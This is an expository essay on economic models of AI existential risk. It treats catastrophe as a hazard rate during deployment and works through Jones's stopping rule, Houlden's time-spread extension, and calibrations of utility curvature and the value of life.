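# Catastrophe Risk as a Hazard Rate During AI Deployment: Survival-Weighted Welfare and When to Stop

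## Hazard rates, survival probability and discounted welfare

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up economic growth, but many AI researchers warn that it may also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly large, irreversible loss. In recent years economists have studied this trade-off with formal models in which a planner who seeks the highest expected welfare decides whether to deploy a risky AI, and for how long. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked under what conditions rapid progress should continue or stop.

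The answer depends in part on how the modeller represents the danger. One option is a lump risk, in which the planner switches the AI on and everyone dies at once with a probability of, say, 10%. The alternative is a hazard that lasts for as long as the technology runs. Each further month then adds some chance of catastrophe, and future welfare is weighted by the probability that people survive to enjoy it. Economists applied the mathematics of hazards to human mortality, machine breakdown and ecosystem collapse long before the debate about AI.

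### From a hazard rate to a probability of survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Over a very short interval of length Δt, a world that has survived so far has a probability δΔt of catastrophe and 1 − δΔt of surviving.

To find the probability of surviving a longer period, cut the period into many short intervals. The world survives the whole only if it survives every interval, so its chance is the product of all the terms 1 − δΔt. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and for a small δΔt the logarithm of 1 − δΔt is very nearly −δΔt. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral, and the probability of survival to date t is

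S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(x) dx).

Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, derive the formula this way for fisheries and other natural systems that can collapse without warning. It holds whether the hazard rate is constant, rising or falling. The integral in the formula is the cumulative hazard, H, so S = e^(−H) and the probability of catastrophe during the period is 1 − e^(−H).

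Cumulative hazard can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. Its advantage over probability is that the cumulative hazards of two successive decades sum to the cumulative hazard of the full twenty years. Hazards from different sources also add. If a person faces an ordinary mortality rate m as well as the catastrophe rate δ, the chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), and Jones points out that only the sum of the two rates matters to that person.

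When the hazard rate is constant, the survival probability reduces to S(t) = e^(−δt), and the average time until the catastrophe is 1/δ. At a rate of 1% a year, that average is 100 years, but the probability that the catastrophe has already happened passes one half after 69 years. The probability of surviving ten more years is e^(−10δ) whether the world has just deployed the AI or has run it safely for a century. A constant hazard rate is a strong assumption because it means that a long safe record neither reduces the danger nor counts as evidence that the danger was small to begin with.

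Some published estimates of AI risk are rates and others are total probabilities over a period, but either can be converted into the other. Multiplying a rate by the length of the period gives H, and the total probability is then 1 − e^(−H). To convert a total probability p back into a rate, H is calculated as −ln(1 − p) and divided by the length of the period.

| Estimate | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of catastrophe | Hazard rate |
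|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year for 40 years | 0.40 | 33% | 1% a year |
| 10% within a decade | 0.105 | 10% | 1.05% a year |
| 1% a month for a year | 0.12 | 11% | 1% a month |
| 75% within 18 months | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 75% | 7.7% a month on average |

The 40-year case comes from Jones, who chose the rate of 1% a year purely as an illustration. The last two cases come from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It applies to a full-speed "takeoff", the 18 months in which AI would go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything.

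Converting a cumulative hazard to a probability changes little when the hazard is small, since a cumulative hazard of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995%. The gap widens as the hazard grows. Forty years at 1% a year give a 33% chance of catastrophe, not 40%, because the risk in later years applies only to worlds that survived the earlier ones. A hazard of 7.7% a month equals 0.92 a year, but the probability of catastrophe within twelve months at that rate is 60%, not 92%.

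Over very long periods, how the hazard changes matters more than its starting level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. Any constant hazard, however low, accumulates without limit. At 1% a year, the chance of lasting 500 years is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. If the rate instead starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% annually, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.5 and the chance of indefinite survival is about 61%. A planner who deploys a risky AI for a limited time and then removes the danger altogether also faces a finite cumulative hazard, because H stops growing when the deployment ends.

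### Why a constant hazard works like discounting

These models define welfare using flow utility, u(c), the well-being a person gets per year from consuming an amount c. The planner adds up flow utility over time, giving later years less weight at a discount rate ρ. Without risk, total welfare per person is the integral of e^(−ρt)u(c) over all future dates.

Now let a catastrophe cut the stream off at an unknown date. The utility of year t arrives only if the catastrophe has not come by then, and the probability of that is S(t). Expected welfare is therefore

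W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(c(t)) dt,

and with a constant hazard, where S(t) = e^(−δt), the two exponentials merge:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(ρ+δ)t) u(c(t)) dt.

The hazard rate acts as an addition to the discount rate. If a planner cannot change a hazard of 1% a year and discounts at 1%, she ranks all consumption plans in the same order as a planner who faces no hazard and discounts at 2%. If flow utility is constant, the integral equals u/(ρ+δ). At a discount rate of 1%, a safe future is therefore worth 100 years of present utility, and a permanent hazard of 1% a year cuts that to 50.

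The two rates have different justifications. Many philosophers and economists object to giving people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. That objection does not apply to δ, which reflects only the possibility that those people will never live. According to Tsur and Zemel (2007), in *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks*, this possibility was the main reason the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, gave for any discounting beyond the allowance for rising incomes. Its rate was 0.1% a year, which amounts to a risk of nearly 10% per century. A modeller who borrows such a rate and adds a separate hazard for AI has to check that the rate does not already include the AI risk. In what follows, ρ excludes it.

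The equivalence needs two qualifications when the hazard comes from deploying an AI. First, the extra discounting lasts only while the AI runs, and the planner then goes back to discounting at ρ if no other danger remains. Second, the survival factor still multiplies the welfare of every later year. After ten years at a hazard of 1% a year, each later year counts for about 90% of what it would have counted for without the AI, no matter how safe those later years are.

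The other qualification is that a planner may be able to control the hazard. A traveller who cannot affect the risk of an accident may as well treat it as a reason to enjoy things early, but when a planner decides whether the risky technology runs at all, the "discount rate" is partly a result of the planner's own policy. This is central to Tsur and Zemel's climate model, in which the hazard depends on the stock of greenhouse gases. They call ρ plus the hazard the "hazard-inclusive" rate of time preference. Households in the model allow for the hazard when they save, but each ignores its own contribution to it. Without intervention, the economy ends up emitting as much as is profitable, whereas the optimal policy stops emissions at a finite date.

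### What it means to set welfare after extinction to zero

The formula for W has no term for the years after a catastrophe, which amounts to giving extinction a flow utility of zero. Part of that choice is harmless. If extinction instead has flow utility d, expected utility at date t is S·u + (1 − S)·d, which equals d + S·(u − d). No policy changes the first term, so only the difference in utility between living and not living affects the decision, and the planner can measure utility relative to d. Jones therefore calls the zero a free normalisation.

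If extinction is assigned a welfare of zero, the modeller has to make sure that a life worth living scores above zero. Some of the most common utility functions in economics are negative at every level of consumption, and a planner who maximised one of them with extinction set at zero would prefer extinction to survival. Tsur and Zemel note that the normalisation therefore restricts the parameters, because the event does damage only if expected welfare before it is positive. In their model, however, zero represents life at a fixed, reduced level of consumption rather than extinction.

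Setting the value to zero also ignores any welfare after the catastrophe, so the planner needs another term if survivors rebuild or if some successor's welfare counts. Polasky and colleagues add this term inside the integral, where the expression becomes e^(−(ρ+δ)t)[u(c) + δD] and D is the discounted welfare that follows a catastrophe. A positive D reduces the expected loss from the hazard, while a negative D, for an outcome worse than extinction, increases it. Discounting alone cannot represent an outcome worse than extinction.

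The planner simply adds up individual welfare, which is also an ethical assumption. Jones observes that it makes a policy under which 10% of the population dies each period as bad as one with a 10% chance of human extinction, because each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could justify more cautious limits than his models produce.

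### The curvature of utility and the value of a year of life

Running the AI raises consumption and lowers the probability of survival, so the planner needs an exchange rate between the two. Suppose a policy raises everyone's consumption by a small fraction x and lowers the probability of survival by a small fraction p. The gain in utility is x·u′(c)·c, where u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption, the extra well-being from one more unit. The loss is p·u(c). The two balance when x = p·v(c), with

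v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

This ratio is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for the United States. He starts from a value of a statistical life of around $10 million, which economists infer from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. Dividing that by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio is a little over 6. At that value, a policy that lowers everyone's chance of survival by 1% has to raise consumption by about 6% to break even.

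The calibration extrapolates far beyond the evidence. People reveal the value of a statistical life through choices such as whether to take a slightly more dangerous job for slightly better pay. Those choices don't directly show what people would accept for a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, so the models have to assume that the same ratio applies.

How v(c) changes as people get richer depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a form that is standard in macroeconomics:

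u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1.

The constant ū is there to make life better than death. With γ above 1 the term in c is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so flow utility can never rise above ū, even with infinite consumption. With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, utility has no upper limit, although it climbs slowly. Dividing u by u′c gives v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or simply ū + ln c in the logarithmic case. Jones sets present US consumption at 1 and then picks ū for each γ so that v comes out at 6 today. The rest is arithmetic:

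| γ | ū | Flow utility today | Flow utility at 10 times today's consumption | Upper limit of flow utility | v at twice today's consumption | v at 10 times today's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 8.3 | none | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 7 | 13 | 69 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.5 | 25.5 | about 650 |

All three rows fit the same evidence about the United States today, but they diverge once consumption grows. With γ = 2, a society ten times as rich would have to more than triple its consumption to make up for a 1% loss of survival. The rule x = p·v(c) understates this, giving a rise of 69%, because it holds only for small changes and utility here is already close to its limit. With logarithmic utility, a rise of about 9% would be enough. At γ = 2, no amount of wealth can raise flow utility by more than a sixth, from 6 to 7, so a planner whose only alternative was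 today's consumption for ever would refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Logarithmic utility has no such limit. Much of the disagreement between models of AI risk is due to this one parameter, and calibrating to present-day risk choices does not determine its value.

The same formula implies that people with different incomes will judge the gamble differently. At half of average US consumption, v is 2.5 if γ = 2, so a rise in consumption of less than 3% makes up for a 1% loss of survival. Jones concludes that poorer people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

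### Where the technique comes from

Economists usually trace the weighting of utility by survival to Yaari (1965), *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, which studies how a person should plan consumption without knowing how long they will live. In Yaari's model, each future year's utility is weighted by the chance of being alive, so the person's total discount rate is the mortality rate plus a rate of pure time preference. Bommier (2007), *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, points out that this result assumes lifetime utility is a plain sum over the years lived, which makes people neutral towards risk in the length of life. Without time preference, someone with steady consumption would be indifferent between 40 more years for certain and a coin toss between 20 and 60. Bommier shows that people who dislike such gambles discount the future by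 more than the mortality rate, because they consume early to avoid a life that is both short and poor. Models of AI catastrophe make the same assumption as Yaari's, so without pure time preference their planner is indifferent between a thousand more years of civilisation and an even chance of two thousand or none.

Yaari's consumer cannot change the date of death, but environmental economists let the planner's choices alter the probability of disaster, which is the step that matters most for AI. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, considered nuclear waste, damage to the ozone layer and the exhaustion of a resource of unknown size, and defined a catastrophe as an event that cuts society's utility to zero. In her pollution model, the disaster is temporary and grows more likely as the stock of pollution rises. The planner may then face two steady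 states, one with little pollution and one with a lot, and which is better depends partly on the starting level. In her resource model, the disaster is permanent. Each further unit extracted may be the last, which gives society a motive to conserve. The strength of this motive is proportional to v(c) − 1 in the notation above, so the more a period of life is worth relative to what people consume in it, the more slowly they should use up the resource.

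Later authors studied hazards that depend on the state of the environment. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, analysed an irreversible disaster whose risk never falls as pollution builds up. William Reed had already shown how to turn such a stochastic problem into a deterministic one by tracking the survival probability alongside the physical stocks. The planner then maximises a single integral like the one for W.

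In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel (1996) changed the source of the uncertainty by assuming that a fixed but unknown level of pollution triggers the event. Any level that society has already reached without disaster is then safe to maintain, and only a further rise is dangerous. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, staying at the same level is never safe. Tsur and Zemel find a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to hold pollution steady, rather than a single best level.

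Polasky and colleagues distinguished four cases, according to whether the planner can influence the hazard and whether the event destroys the resource or only slows its growth. If the event destroys the resource and the planner cannot influence the hazard, the hazard acts as pure discounting, and the best response is to exploit the resource more heavily. If the planner can influence the hazard, there is also a reason to exploit the resource less, so the net effect is ambiguous. When the event only slows growth, it is best to exploit the resource less if the planner can influence the hazard; otherwise the hazard does not affect the best policy before the event.

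An AI that could end human history falls under the ambiguous case, in which the loss is total and the hazard can be controlled. Gan places his model of AI development in this line of work and adds a second stock, the knowledge accumulated from safety research, which lowers the hazard of every later system.

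## Jones's model: all the growth and all the risk at once

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, devised one of the simplest models in which a planner decides how much to use a dangerous AI. It treats the whole deployment as a single moment, so the planner chooses only one number, which a single equation determines. The figures below come from his November 2023 working paper. The journal version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, and its abstract differs from the working paper's only in style.

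### What the planner chooses

The planner chooses T, the number of years the AI runs. Consumption per person grows at rate g during the run and the hazard rate is δ, so a run of T years raises consumption from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT) and leaves a survival probability of e^(−δT). These years take no time in the model, so the world either ends or survives as soon as the planner chooses T, and the survivors consume c forever.

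T is therefore closer to a dose than to a stretch of calendar time. Jones calls it the intensity of use. His September 2023 draft described a run of "40 years", and in November he changed this to "the equivalent of 40 years".

Survivors receive flow utility u(c) every year without end, which is worth u(c)/ρ per person at a discount rate of ρ. With N people and a welfare of zero after extinction, expected welfare is

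W(T) = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

A longer run makes the first factor smaller and the last one larger.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the planner considers making the run slightly longer. Per extra year, the probability of survival falls by a fraction δ, which costs δ·u(c) in flow utility. Consumption rises by g·c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), so the gain is g·u′(c)·c. At the best T, the cost equals the gain:

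δ·u(c*) = g·u′(c*)·c*.

Dividing both sides by δ·u′(c*)·c* gives Jones's stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, at the level of consumption at which the planner stops the AI. The right side, which Jones calls the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio, is the percentage growth in consumption that the AI delivers for each percentage point of extinction risk. If the AI adds 10% to consumption and 1% to the risk each year, the ratio is 10. An American for whom a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption would need only a 6% rise in consumption to accept that risk, so the AI is worth running. As consumption grows, people demand a larger rise for the same risk, and the planner stops the AI when they demand 10%.

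This last step requires v(c) to rise as people get richer, which it does whenever γ, the curvature of utility, is 1 or more. The planner then has a single stopping point and no reason to restart the AI later. The length of the run follows from the growth needed to reach c*:

T* = ln(c*/c₀)/g.

The rule does not depend on population size N or the discount rate ρ, because N/ρ multiplies both the loss and the gain and so cancels. A larger population has more lives to lose, but also more people who get richer. A more patient planner gives more weight to the centuries that extinction would destroy, but also to the higher consumption people would enjoy in them. Steady population growth at rate n replaces ρ with ρ − n, which cancels in the same way.

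As a result, a common argument for caution, that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, has no effect on T* in Jones's model. The gain and the loss cancel this way only if they last equally long. They do in this model, because the survivors keep their higher consumption forever and consumption would never have grown without the AI.

### The results and their inputs

Jones sets economic growth with AI at 10% a year, compared with the 2% a year that US income per person has averaged over the past 150 years. He says this gives the AI the benefit of the doubt. In a growth model driven by research, 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. The value of a year of life starts at 6. He tries hazard rates of 1% and 2% a year, which he calls "completely made up".

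| Curvature γ | Consumption when the AI stops, at δ = 1% (today = 1) | Best run at δ = 1% | Extinction risk of that run | Best run at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 years | 33% | none |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 years | 4% | none |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 years | 2% | none |

With logarithmic utility and a hazard of 1% a year, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a two-in-three chance of making everyone 55 times as rich. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870 and is now roughly 55 times that of the world's poorest countries.

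At a hazard of 2% a year, the planner never switches the AI on. The benefit-cost ratio is now 5, but the value of a year of life, v(c₀), is already 6, so the risk outweighs the growth from the first moment of use. Curvature doesn't change this result, because Jones chooses the constant in the utility function so that v(c₀) equals 6 for every γ. Whether to start depends only on g, δ and v(c₀). With Jones's inputs, the planner starts only if the hazard rate is below 10%/6, or about 1.67% a year.

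Jones reports only the two hazard rates, which makes the change look like a sudden jump. Applying his formula to other rates shows a steadier decline in the length of the run, along with a less obvious pattern in the total risk:

| Hazard rate δ | Best run, γ = 1 | Extinction risk, γ = 1 | Best run, γ = 2 | Extinction risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% a year | 340 years | 57% | 17.7 years | 4.3% |
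| 0.5% a year | 140 years | 50% | 11 years | 5.3% |
| 1% a year | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| 1.5% a year | 6.7 years | 9.5% | 0.9 years | 1.4% |
| 2% a year | none | 0 | none | 0 |

Under logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a higher total probability of extinction when the AI is safer, because the planner runs it for so much longer. The cumulative hazard of the best run is 1 − 6δ/g, which approaches 1 as the hazard rate δ falls towards zero, so the total risk approaches 63%. With γ = 2, the total risk peaks at about 5.4% and then declines as the hazard rate falls further. The longest runs in the table are hard to take literally, since 140 years of growth at 10% would multiply consumption by 1.2 million.

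### How far the numbers depend on the calibration

The recommendation never to start the AI at δ = 2% is fragile, because the value of a year of life, about 6 years of consumption, is only slightly above the cutoff of 5. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, keeps the value of a statistical life at $10 million but uses a newer figure for US consumption per person, $56,000 instead of about $40,000. The value of a remaining life is then about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 per year of life when spread over 40 years as in the earlier calibration. With these figures, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 5 years at a hazard of 2%, with a 9.5% risk of extinction. At γ = 2, the best run would be about ten months.

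The growth rate matters just as much. At a hazard of 1% a year, an AI that produced growth of less than 6% would not be worth using at all. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presents simulations in which growth eventually explodes, but slowly, because the tasks that are hardest to automate hold back the rest of the economy. If that is right, 10% is too high an estimate of growth in the early years of deployment.

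A slower AI may also be less dangerous, though. Jones notes that the worlds where AI transforms living standards are probably the ones where it poses the greatest existential risk. If g and δ rise or fall together, their ratio varies less than either one does. Doubling both halves the run but leaves c* and the total risk unchanged, so the hazard rate alone is not enough to judge whether an AI is too dangerous to use. For example, an AI with 20% growth and a 2% hazard would run for 20 years under logarithmic utility, again with a 33% risk.

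In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive.

### Why curvature changes the answer so much

In all three rows of Jones's table, the planner stops when the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. The rows differ in how much richer people have to become before that happens.

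With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's US level. This value reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. With γ = 3, the value rises with the square of consumption, so a 27% increase in consumption is enough. At 10% growth, these increases take 40, 4.5 and 2.4 years.

Using the wrong curvature could leave people worse off. If the planner ran the AI for 40 years and γ was really 2, expected flow utility would fall from 6 to about 4.7, because people would have risked extinction for wealth that added little to their lives. Even when γ is 1, the 40-year run only raises expected flow utility from 6 to 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would achieve nearly four fifths of that gain with an extinction risk of 18% instead of 33%, so a planner who doubted any of the inputs would have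 good reason to stop early.

Below γ = 1 there may be no stopping point. At γ = 0.9 and a hazard of 1%, the value of a year of life rises towards 10 without reaching it, so a longer run always raises expected welfare, even as the chance of survival approaches zero. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a similar divide in a richer model. When curvature is above 1, their planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more, and the amount depends more strongly on the growth rate.

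Jones treats the result for logarithmic utility as evidence about the utility function. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, he described a similar one-in-three result from a model in which the danger is a one-time gamble. He said he learned from it that he is "not log utility at all", since he would never take such a chance. This is a reasonable test, because data on everyday risks leave the curvature of the utility function open. But refusing the gamble does not establish that γ is 2 or 3, because someone with logarithmic utility might also refuse it if they think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

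### Richer and poorer people

The stopping rule sets a level of consumption at which to stop, so people who start further below it want a longer run. If γ = 2, the hazard is 1% a year, and AI growth raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, people at the US average want to run the AI for 4.5 years. People with half the average want 11.5 years, with a total risk of about 11%. People with twice the average would never start, because a year of life is already worth 13 years of consumption to them, which is more than 10, the ratio of growth to hazard.

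At a hazard of 2%, the average American also prefers not to start, but people at half the average still want more than five years. Since everyone faces the same extinction risk, no choice of T can suit all of them. Jones also suggests in the Stanford article that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to take these gambles because they may tolerate more risk than the average person.

The formula becomes unreliable for the very poor. At γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative below a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The calibration therefore implies that billions of people have lives worse than death, which they do not believe. Jones mentions a related limit, credited to the economist Sherwin Rosen, that there are reasons to think a year of life cannot be worth less than that year's consumption. The model supports the claim that poorer people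 would accept more risk, but it cannot be used to estimate how much more the poorest would accept.

### What Jones leaves out

No one can change the hazard rate in this model, so the planner can reduce the danger only by using the AI less. Jones acknowledges that investment in safety may lower the risk and that it may be best to delay the AI in the meantime. Calculations like his would then apply once nobody can lower the risk any further. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to calculate how long a planner should pause.

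Jones's planner also regards extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and the results depend heavily on this assumption. At today's consumption, a planner who thinks extinction is twice as bad would demand a 12% rise in consumption for each percentage point of extinction risk, instead of 6%. AI that carries a hazard of 1% a year raises consumption by only 10% a year, so she would never switch it on, even with logarithmic utility.

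Finally, the model has no passage of time, so it leaves out both the wait for growth and the years people live before a catastrophe. In a real 40-year deployment, people would wait decades for the full 55-fold gain, and if a catastrophe came in the thirtieth year, they would still have lived the years before it.

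## Spreading the risk over the deployment period

Houlden's 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum puts time back into Jones's model. Each year the AI runs, consumption grows and the risk of catastrophe accumulates. Welfare after the shutdown is weighted by the probability that people survive to enjoy it.

### The two terms of the welfare function

The planner switches the AI on at date 0 and switches it off for good at date T. In between, consumption per person grows from c₀ to c_T = c₀e^(gT). With a constant population, expected welfare per person is

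W(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−(ρ+δ)t) u(c₀e^(gt)) dt + e^(−(ρ+δ)T) V(c_T).

The first term is the welfare that people enjoy while at risk. It multiplies each year's utility by e^(−ρt) because that utility comes later, and by e^(−δt) because the world may have ended by then.

The second term covers welfare after the shutdown. The continuation value V(c_T) is the discounted welfare expected from then on, given survival until then. The factor e^(−ρT) discounts this value for the T years before the shutdown, and e^(−δT) is the probability of surviving those years.

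In the simplest case, consumption stays at c_T after the shutdown and no danger remains, so V(c_T) = u(c_T)/ρ. Jones makes the same assumption about the survivors, so using it here isolates the effect of timing. Houlden's own continuation value also includes economic growth without the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise the literature on this trade-off for using static models and treating stagnation as perfectly safe. Houlden's function is dynamic, but it still treats stagnation as perfectly safe as long as V contains no hazard.

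### What the timing of the risk is worth by itself

Suppose for a moment that the AI brings no growth, so that flow utility stays at a constant u. Without the AI, welfare is u/ρ. With a hazard that lasts for T years, the two terms of W(T) become

u · (1 − e^(−(ρ+δ)T))/(ρ+δ) + e^(−(ρ+δ)T) · u/ρ.

Dividing this by u/ρ and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of welfare that the hazard destroys:

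share lost = δ/(ρ+δ) · (1 − e^(−(ρ+δ)T)).

At a discount rate of 2% and a hazard of 1% a year for 40 years, the share of expected welfare lost is one third of 0.699, or 23%. The probability of catastrophe over those years is 33%, so a planner who took the whole risk on the first day would lose 33% of expected welfare. Spreading the risk reduces the loss because a catastrophe at date t destroys only the welfare still to come, which is a fraction e^(−ρt) of the original total. The share lost is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the average of that fraction over the dates when it might happen.

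The same reasoning gives limits for any other timing. If the total probability of catastrophe is p, the share lost can't exceed p, which is the loss when all the risk comes at the start. It can't be less than p·e^(−ρT), which is the loss when all the risk comes at the end. For a total risk of 33% over 40 years, the shares are as follows:

| Discount rate ρ | All risk at the start | Risk spread evenly (δ = 1%) | All risk at the end |
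|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| 1% | 33% | 28% | 22% |
| 2% | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| 4% | 33% | 17% | 7% |

A single gamble can produce the same loss as the spread-out hazard only if it comes at the right date, which is a little after year 17 at a 2% discount rate.

The gap vanishes as ρ approaches zero because the planner is then comparing 40 years with an endless future, so the years people live before a catastrophe become a negligible part of the total. This result depends on the planner's unlimited horizon. A selfish individual has a limited number of years left, so that person loses less if the catastrophe comes later, even without any time preference. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones places a one-time gamble at the end of a period of 5 to 20 years, with 10 years as the baseline. A 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $10 million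 at the start, but by the time of the gamble only 30 of the 40 expected years are left, worth $7.5 million. Discounting at 1% a year takes off roughly another tenth. Together these adjustments lower the stake from about 180 years of consumption to about 120, and most of the fall comes from the decade already lived.

In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a selfish person adds the ordinary risk of death to the risk of extinction when discounting the future. A dynasty of constant size replaces its dead, so only the extinction risk remains in its discount rate. Someone with no time preference and a 1% yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes would therefore use the 1% row of the table, while a planner who cares equally about all generations would use the top row.

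*The Economics of p(doom)* shows how strongly delay can affect the tolerable risk. It separates immediate from delayed extinction, and describes Jones's risk as one-off, because it assumes that AI may be well aligned at first and go wrong later. With a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30% a year, its planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If the danger comes after 50 years, she accepts up to 1.24%, even with a further 0.003% chance of extinction at the outset. The delayed limit is 4.4 times as high, close to the factor of 4.5 from discounting at 3% for 50 years.

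### A 40-year run, worked through

Growth complicates the comparison because spreading the deployment over time delays the benefits as well as the danger. In Jones's case with logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c and present consumption is 1. AI brings growth of 10% a year and a hazard of 1% a year. The discount rate is 2%, and growth stops at the shutdown. Under Jones's stopping rule, AI runs for 40 years, during which flow utility rises from 6 to 10.

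Putting these inputs into the model gives the following values, which neither Jones nor Houlden reports. When the hazard is spread out, the calculation mainly uses two integrals. Over 40 years, e^(−0.03t) integrates to 23.29 and t·e^(−0.03t) integrates to 374.9. Since flow utility in year t is 6 + 0.1t, welfare during the deployment is 6 × 23.29 + 0.1 × 374.9 = 177.

| Timing | Calculation | Expected welfare | Equivalent safe, permanent change in today's consumption |
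|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 6/0.02 | 300 | none |
| Growth and risk both immediate | e^(−0.4) × 10/0.02 = 0.670 × 500 | 335 | +102% |
| Growth and risk both spread over 40 years | 177 + e^(−1.2) × 500 = 177 + 151 | 328 | +75% |
| Growth spread over 40 years, all risk first | e^(−0.4) × (213 + e^(−0.8) × 500) = 0.670 × 438 | 293 | −12% |

The 213 in the last row is the welfare from the 40 years of growth, discounted only at 2%, because a world that survives the initial gamble faces no further hazard.

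The last column expresses welfare as the safe, permanent rise in everyone's consumption that would be worth as much. In Jones's version, a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times as rich is worth about as much as a safe, permanent doubling of consumption. When both growth and risk are spread over the deployment period, the same run is worth a safe rise of 75%. More than half of the 328 units of welfare come from the deployment years, which contribute nothing in Jones's version.

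Jones's figure of 335 is close to 328 because his shortcut contains two errors that nearly offset each other. It treats the growth as immediate, which raises estimated welfare, and the risk as immediate, which lowers it. If all the growth came at once but the hazard was spread over 40 years, welfare would be 384. Delaying the growth as well lowers it by 56, to 328. A model that corrects only one of the errors can therefore be less accurate than one that contains both. For example, the last row of the table has realistic growth but puts the entire risk on the first day, which reverses the conclusion about whether a 40-year run is worth having.

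That reversal depends on the discount rate. Below about 1.6% a year, the 40-year run beats never deploying even when all the risk comes first.

### Why the stopping rule stays the same

To find the best length of run, differentiate W with respect to T. Extending the run adds the utility of one more moment of deployment to the first term. It also changes the second term in two ways, by lowering the weight on V and by raising the consumption that V depends on. The result is

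dW/dT = e^(−(ρ+δ)T) · [u(c_T) + g·c_T·V′(c_T) − ρV(c_T) − δV(c_T)].

The bracket adds up the effects of running the AI for one more year. People get the utility u(c_T) of living through that year, and they start life after the shutdown with consumption higher by g·c_T. But the period after the shutdown also begins a year later, which lowers its value by ρV, and the world may end before it begins, which lowers its value by a further δV. This derivative holds for any continuation value that depends only on consumption at the shutdown.

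Without outside growth or later danger, V = u/ρ. The postponement cost ρV then equals u(c_T), so it cancels the utility of the extra year. People live that year at the same consumption whether the AI is on or off at that moment. What remains is

dW/dT = e^(−(ρ+δ)T) · (1/ρ) · [g·u′(c_T)·c_T − δ·u(c_T)].

Setting the bracket to zero gives v(c_T) = g/δ, the same stopping rule as in Jones's model. In the example, after 20 years flow utility is 8 and V is 400. Another year adds 8 from living through it and 5 from higher consumption afterwards. Postponement subtracts 8 and the risk subtracts 4, which leaves a net gain of 1. After 40 years the growth still adds 5, but V has risen to 500, so the risk also subtracts 5 and the net gain is zero. After 50 years the risk subtracts 5.5, more than the growth adds, so the planner has run the AI for too long.

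The rule still holds because a planner who has reached year 20 has already survived the first 20 years of risk, and no decision can change that risk. If she continues, she accepts a small chance of losing all remaining welfare in exchange for a small, permanent rise in consumption. Jones's planner compares the same two quantities when deciding on a slightly larger dose. The loss and the gain both begin now and last for ever, so discounting scales them equally and does not affect the decision. Nobody therefore has a reason to change the plan halfway through. Survivors who recalculated from scratch in year 20 would choose to continue for another 20 years.

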